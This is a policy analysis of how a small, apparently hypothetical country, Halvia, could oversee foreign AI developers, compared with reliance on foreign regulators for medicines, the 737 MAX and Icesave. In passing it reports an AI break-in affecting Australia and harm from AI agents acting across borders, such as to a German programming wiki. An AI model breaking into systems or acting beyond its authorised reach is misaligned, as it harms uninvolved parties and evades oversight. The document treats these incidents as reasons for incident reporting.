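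| Australia's plan, November 2026 | Nothing so far | Nothing so far | The bill is not yet before parliament |

### Representatives and purchasing conditions

Halvia could make a developer easier to reach by requiring it to appoint a local representative. The EU does this for general-purpose models, and the representative has to keep a copy of the technical documents for the authorities. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires large foreign AI companies with no Korean office to appoint a representative, for example if they have at least a million Korean users a day. A million people is about 2% of Koreans, and the same share of Halvians would be about 115,000.

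A representative gives Halvian officials someone to send questions to and Halvian courts someone to serve papers on, but it doesn't give them any assets to seize. In Korea, a company that fails to appoint one faces a fine of at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so large developers presumably appoint one because it is cheap and they want good relations with the ministry. A local law firm could do the job in Halvia. A representative would be useful after an incident, when the health authority needs an answer within a day, but almost useless against a developer that has decided to ignore the law.

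A country can set purchasing conditions, such as those in Japan's 2026 guideline, without having to force a foreign company to comply, because a company that refuses doesn't get the contract. Halvia's hospitals and tax office could set the same terms now.

How much public bodies could ask for depends on how much they buy. If they account for €4 million of the developer's Halvian revenue, the profit at stake is €1.2 million. That is enough to obtain documents the developer has already written, but not to justify a €4 million test. If eleven countries put the same clause in their contracts, the profit at stake is €13.2 million and the test becomes worthwhile for the developer. Hacker and colleagues also suggest that states gain negotiating power by pooling their demand, but are unsure whether the investment would be worthwhile.

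A banking supervisor can create similar pressure without buying anything. In April 2026 Australia's financial regulator said it would act against firms that fail to control AI risks, after a review found that banks, insurers and pension funds relied too heavily on outside AI vendors (Bloomberg Government, *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls*, 2026). Banks that have to show their supervisor how they would manage without a vendor have a good reason to negotiate better terms, and they are all negotiating with that vendor at the same time.

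### Should small countries try to bind developers at all?

Hacker and colleagues think that countries like Halvia are well placed to enforce rules at home. Adapting a leading model is ordinary software work that takes far fewer resources than training one, so they expect many firms to do it. No single firm would then be strong enough to defy the regulator or hire away all its experts, and firms that follow the rules would have a reason to complain about rivals that don't. They say this depends on a varied market, but Halvia may not have one. In a country of six million, one software firm could supply nearly every hospital, and a regulator would hesitate to shut it down.

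They are much less hopeful that one country can bind developers abroad, since only a few "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their laws there. They argue that the rest should form coalitions in the organisations that write international technical standards, where each country's standards body usually has one vote. Europe's AI Act presumes that a company following certain recognised standards complies with the law. A country that helps to write such a standard could influence what American developers do for their European customers, even if no developer would listen to it alone.

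Each member country has one vote at the International Organization for Standardization, but small countries can block a standard more easily than they can pass one. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries vote, Halvia and ten partners could stop a draft with their eleven votes, but they would need 30 to pass one. A veto does little for a coalition that wants stricter rules. Company engineers also do much of the drafting, and the work is slow. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because the standards weren't ready, and a developer can release several models while a committee argues over definitions. Standards are probably a good way to agree on how to run a test, but somebody still has to make the developer take it.

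Leicht doubts that even the EU can make a foreign AI developer comply for long. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool, but argues that once any rule seriously burdens a developer, the developer can ask the US government for help and use its own economic weight. He thinks foreign rules for technology companies work best when they attract little attention, as with the GDPR, because officials can build habits of compliance before politicians notice, whereas AI already attracts a lot of attention. A small country would also face trade pressure, and would be using its limited influence on a global problem.

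He would rather middle powers prepare for future models. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to build defences. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, a middle power can't tax those companies and redistribute the money as the United States could. For Halvia, this would mean better cyber defences, help for workers and competent use of AI, with very little regulation of developers.

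Australia's experience is the best reply to Leicht. A government can't defend its systems against a break-in it doesn't know about, and Australia didn't know about the June incident until September because only OpenAI could have told it. Preparing for AI therefore requires, at a minimum, that developers have a duty to report what their models have done. Leicht doubts that Europe's transparency rules add much to California's, but California's incident reports don't go to Canberra or to Halvia. Reporting also costs developers little, so they have little reason to ask Washington to fight the duty.

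The cases support Leicht on demands that are hard for developers to meet. Italy and the countries that blocked Grok obtained notices, forms, filters and written promises, but none of them is known to have made a developer train a model differently. The cases also count against Hacker and colleagues' view that deployer states can influence developers only by cooperating, since Indonesia acted alone and got a written commitment, although it got only what was easy for the developer to give.

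Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, goes further than Leicht, arguing that private companies have already taken the power that middle powers hope to share. Newman notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP. But this compares what investors would pay for a company with what a country produces in a year, which is weak evidence of who can give orders to whom. An Indonesian ministry, for example, was able to cut off Grok over a weekend.

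### What a coalition would have to agree on

The Lowy Institute argues that an AI company might dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to dismiss a whole bloc's. It cites a November statement in which Japan and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, called for international AI arrangements that preserve a choice of technology providers. It also reports that the Philippines has, for now, declined a deal for new data centres that would have operated under American law. Countries can set terms for what companies build on their land, but this power may be weakening. President Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and such a tax would leave Halvia with less to offer or withhold.

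Britain is planning something broader. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Halvia most needs the disclosure part. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States and China, so the compact can be only as strict as those two governments, home to most frontier developers, will accept. Burnham also wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so Britain would enter the talks without a condition of its own for developers to meet.

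A smaller group of countries could start without the United States or China. Chatham House has argued that middle powers cope better with cyber threats when they work together. The easiest first step would be sharing incident reports, which costs each country almost nothing. Testing is more expensive. Britain had earmarked €116 million for its AI Safety Institute when Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2024. Halvia couldn't match that alone, but eleven countries of its size would have 66 million people, close to Britain's population, and could pay for a similar institute at about the same cost per person.

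The harder part for a coalition is staying together. Leicht discusses a proposal by two campaign organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for middle powers to threaten the digital infrastructure that the United States relies on. He thinks it would fail partly because any member would gain so much by dropping out. Milder coalitions face the same problem to a lesser degree. The developer could offer one member early access to its next model, or a data centre, in return for dropping the shared demand. If the developer makes €9 million of profit in each country, the stricter model would still pay for itself after seven of the eleven members had left. If the developer is short of chips and loses only €3 million by leaving each country, a single defection cuts the total loss to €30 million, which is what the stricter model costs, so the developer no longer has a reason to build it.

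## What happens when countries rely on foreign regulators for medicines, aircraft and banks?

Halvia can't pay for a testing institute alone, and a coalition that shared the cost could fall apart. It would be cheaper to use the findings of a foreign authority that has already examined the product. Halvians already rely on foreign regulators in other areas. Their pharmacies sell cancer drugs that nobody in the country has tested, their airline flies aircraft that American or European officials certified, and some of them keep savings with foreign banks. Small countries have relied on foreign regulators for decades, with some good results and some disasters.

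### How Singapore approves a medicine it hasn't tested

The World Health Organization (2020) defines regulatory reliance as a regulator giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while still making its own decision and remaining accountable for it. Recognition goes further, because the regulator accepts the foreign decision itself, usually under a binding agreement, without further assessment.

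A medicines regulator that relies on a foreign assessment at least confirms that the product is the same one that was assessed. It can also check whether the foreign findings apply to its own patients and climate, reassess part of the data, or review the application jointly with other authorities. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) leaves some jobs to national authorities in every case, such as watching for side effects and checking what is on sale.

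Singapore's Health Sciences Authority has three main routes for a new medicine, and it checks less when foreign agencies have already approved the product.

| Route | Foreign approvals needed | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 270 working days |
| Abridged | At least one | 180 working days |
| Verification | At least two, from a short list of agencies | 60 working days |

Singapore's fastest route saves 210 working days, or about ten months. To use it, a company must submit the foreign agencies' full assessment reports and show that the product it will sell in Singapore is identical to the one those agencies assessed. Britain has had a similar procedure since January 2024. It aims to decide within 60 or 110 days on medicines that the EU, the United States or one of five other countries has approved.

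Local checks still matter. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction, and the risk is much higher in people with a gene variant that is common in parts of Asia but rare among Europeans. Trials in mostly European patients would probably have missed this higher risk. In 2013 Singapore made genetic testing standard for patients of Asian ancestry before they start the drug, and cases of the reaction then fell steeply. An American test of Halvia's discharge-summary tool would have a similar gap because it wouldn't include Halvian abbreviations or drug names.

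Reliance clearly saves time, but it is harder to say whether it is as safe as a full review. WHO encourages regulators to track the results, using measures such as money saved, time to market and staff freed for riskier work, none of which shows how many patients were injured.

Good regulators also disagree. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its outside experts, and the European Medicines Agency then recommended refusing it. A country relying on these two regulators could have accepted the drug only if it required approval from one of them rather than both.

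Suppose each of two agencies wrongly approves 2% of the drugs it reviews. If their mistakes were independent, they would both wrongly approve only 0.04% of drugs (0.02 × 0.02). But both read the same company's trials, so the true figure lies between 0.04% and 2%. If the second agency had relied on the first, a country relying on both approvals would be counting one review twice.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

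The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, based on a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, and authorities elsewhere accepted its work with limited checks of their own. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. False sensor readings had triggered MCAS on both flights, and the crashes killed 346 people in total.

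An international panel that included experts from nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete function, which made it harder for the FAA to assess. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In 2020 the transport committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

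Indonesia's regulator was therefore relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. WHO's guidance recommends that regulators base reliance on the original assessment, but that doesn't help if the manufacturer did most of that assessment itself. Much AI testing has the same weakness, because most testing rules let organisations check their own systems.

The FAA also had information that other countries needed. After the Lion Air crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't change the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the estimate became public only in December 2019.

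Foreign authorities could still ground the Boeing 737 MAX without American permission. China did so the day after the Ethiopian crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed a day later, and the United States a day after that.

Not all regulators accepted the FAA's decision to clear the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. The EU and Canada finished their own reviews in January 2021, and both let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA's procedure did not include. China did not clear the aircraft until December 2021. A country with no aircraft engineers could then compare several reviews before deciding, which it could not have done when the aircraft was first certified in 2017.

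### Icesave

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, offered an online savings account called Icesave to British savers from 2006 and Dutch savers from May 2008. Because it used branches instead of separate British and Dutch companies, European single-market rules made Iceland's supervisor responsible for checking that the bank was sound, and Iceland's guarantee fund responsible for covering the first €20,887 of each person's savings. The British and Dutch authorities had little power to keep the bank out.

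The Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, owing about 340,000 British and Dutch savers some €6.7 billion. The deposit guarantee alone came to about €4 billion, or €12,500 for each of Iceland's 320,000 people. An Icelandic inquiry reported in 2010 that the country's three big banks had grown twentyfold in seven years and that their supervisor had lacked the capacity to keep up.

Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's British assets the day after the bank collapsed. Britain and the Netherlands repaid savers and asked Iceland for the money, but Icelandic voters rejected the repayment terms in two referendums. In 2013 the court that oversees Iceland's compliance with single-market rules found that Iceland had not broken them. Sales of the failed bank's assets eventually covered the claims, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2008.

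A British review by Adair Turner, who chaired the financial regulator, concluded in 2009 that Europe needed either more powers for host countries or stronger common supervision. Foreign authorities could have examined or grounded the 737 MAX at any time, but Britain and the Netherlands had given up most of their power to refuse Icesave, and they paid when Iceland's supervision failed.

### Supervising a supplier because local banks depend on it

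Financial regulators now also supervise technology companies that never applied to become banks. In the EU, they do so under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Regulators supervise these companies directly because the financial system depends on them, whatever their nationality.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the EU decides which technology suppliers to designate as critical. Every bank, insurer and fund keeps a register of its technology contracts. The supervisors combine the registers and assess how important each supplier is, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. A supplier they consider critical can object before the final decision. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google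 Cloud and Microsoft.

With a register like this, Halvia would find out that ten of its critical services use the same American model, provided the register listed the model underneath each product as well as the vendor.

The EU's lead overseer can demand information, inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier won't cooperate with its investigations, the fine can reach 1% of average daily worldwide sales for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with yearly sales of €20 billion, that is about €550,000 a day, or about €100 million over six months. A critical supplier from outside the EU also has to set up an EU subsidiary within a year, or European financial firms can't use it. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using a supplier that ignores the overseer.

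Even so, Europe may have only limited control over American cloud companies, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026).

In Britain, the Treasury designates suppliers as critical third parties, usually on the regulators' recommendation. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*).

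Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic, although *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a Bank of England survey found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, those whose failure would matter most. In January, a committee of British MPs asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that European officials said at a Paris conference on 2 December that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. It also reports that some AI companies have shown interest in joining.

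Designation would still leave a gap. *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, stresses that designation isn't the same as authorisation and that oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to finance. A model that never goes offline but gives thousands of customers bad pension advice would raise few concerns under this regime. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sheldon Mills, an FCA official, thinks the country should review whether general-purpose models need regulating because of their influence on people's money decisions.

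Halvia could copy this approach by letting hospitals and banks use a critical supplier only if the supplier opened a local office. At €0.5 million a year, an office would be cheap enough for the American developer to accept even if ten similar countries made the same demand. The rule wouldn't cover the Chinese developer of the banks' model, because that developer provides no continuing service that it could interrupt.

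### Would the same safeguards work for AI?

Relying on foreign regulators has worked best where the importing country could refuse a product after its own review, could see the foreign regulator's findings, could suspend the product quickly, and knew who would pay for harm.

| | Medicines in Singapore | 737 MAX before the crashes | Icesave | Foreign AI models in Halvia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse after a home review | Yes | Yes, but authorities used it little | Very limited | Only for public purchases, unless parliament legislates |
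| Access to foreign findings | Full reports | Not the findings that mattered most | Depended on Iceland | Only what the developer or regulator publishes |
| Power to suspend | Yes | Yes | Very limited before the collapse | Yes for hospitals and banks, no for copies that criminals hold |
| Clear liability | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |

Singapore can shorten its review of a medicine when another agency has already approved it and written down its reasons. No major government approves general-purpose AI models in this way, so for now Halvia could use foreign regulators' work only as evidence in its own review.

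Much of that evidence is secret. In August 2026 the European Commission used its new powers over AI developers for the first time, demanding information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Halvia has no right to see the developers' answers.

A medicines regulator can get a foreign agency's full report if the company consents and the two agencies sign a confidentiality agreement. Financial supervisors in Britain and the EU signed a memorandum in January 2026 to cooperate in overseeing critical suppliers. Halvia could ask for similar agreements with the EU's AI Office and Britain's institute, and could tell hospitals to buy only from developers that consent to sharing. Consenting would take a developer almost no effort, so even a small customer might secure it.

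Halvia has more power to suspend AI systems than it appears to. The health authority can order hospitals to stop using the summary tool, just as China grounded its 737s, and the banking supervisor can order banks to switch off their Chinese model even though the model's developer can't do so itself. But airlines could replace some grounded aircraft with others they already owned, while a hospital without a tested fallback would have to write its summaries by hand.

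AI most resembles Icesave in that whoever is liable may be unable to pay. Suppose the summary tool injures 40 patients a year and each is owed €100,000, for a total of €4 million a year. The Halvian software firm may have only €2 million in assets. Even if a court found the firm liable, most patients would still get nothing, much as Iceland's guarantee fund could not pay €4 billion. Halvia could require the firm to carry insurance before it sells to hospitals, which would give the insurer a reason to ask the American developer for test results.

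### Certifying countries instead of models

Halvia would have far less to check if it could trust a developer's government instead of examining every model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual models, for meeting common standards on overseeing AI. Member countries would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

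The FAA already does something similar in aviation. It assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new services to the United States. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. The proposal also draws on the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

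Certification could help Halvia, because nearly all leading developers are based in a handful of countries, while the number of models grows every month. It would also stop a developer from escaping the rules by moving to a country with lax ones, since its products would lose access to the members' markets.

The Mexican case also shows the system's weakness. Mexico had to respond because its airlines need American passengers. If the United States failed the AI standard, Halvia would have to ban American software and perhaps goods designed with it, and its hospitals would suffer long before any American company did. The system needs members with large markets who would accept damage to their own trade. The United States has rejected global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to apply for a certificate, and few governments would refuse American goods for lack of one.

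Customs officers would also struggle to enforce a ban on products containing AI from uncertified countries. An engineer might have used a chatbot from one of those countries to check the design of a chair, and no inspection of the chair could reveal it. A workable ban would have to be much narrower, covering, for example, access to the models themselves.

Even a fully working system for certifying countries would have missed the failures in this section, because a certificate describes a country's laws and institutions and the harm came from one aircraft and one bank. The FAA was among the world's most respected aviation authorities when it approved the 737 MAX, and Iceland applied the same European banking rules as its neighbours. Halvia could use certification to decide which foreign assessments deserve attention, but its authorities would still need the power to refuse a particular model.

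### Where the comparison breaks

A medicine's formula rarely changes after approval, and when it does, the company usually has to tell the regulator. According to APACMed (2026), an industry report on medical devices, regulators that rely on foreign approvals need to decide what counts as the same product and how much variation to accept. This is much harder for an AI model that its developer updates several times a year.

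If a developer releases a new version every $u$ days and a regulator needs $r$ days to review it, the share of time in which customers are using a reviewed version is

$$1 - \frac{r}{u} \quad \text{when } r < u, \text{ and zero otherwise.}$$

Singapore's fastest route for approving medicines takes 60 working days, or 84 calendar days. If AI models went through a review of that length and a new version came out every 90 days, customers who always used the latest version would be using a reviewed one only 7% of the time. With a new version every month, they would never be using a reviewed one. A two-week review would raise the share to 84% for quarterly updates.

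Hospitals could keep the old version until the review ends. They would then always use a reviewed model, but would wait 84 days for every improvement, including fixes for dangerous faults. Halvia could allow urgent fixes after a short test, but the developer would then have a reason to call every update urgent.

The larger difference is that AI can harm people who never bought it. A country can ground an aircraft or refuse a medicine, but the operators of the German programming wiki had no product to refuse. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". Relying on foreign regulators helps a country decide which products to admit, so it gives little help with an AI agent that can act there without being admitted.

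Nuclear accidents are a closer comparison. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly if a nuclear accident could spread radiation to them. The duty applies even if the affected country bought nothing from the reactor. Under a similar convention for AI, the United States would have had to warn Australia about OpenAI's break-in as soon as it knew. The United States would first need a law requiring OpenAI to report such incidents to the government.
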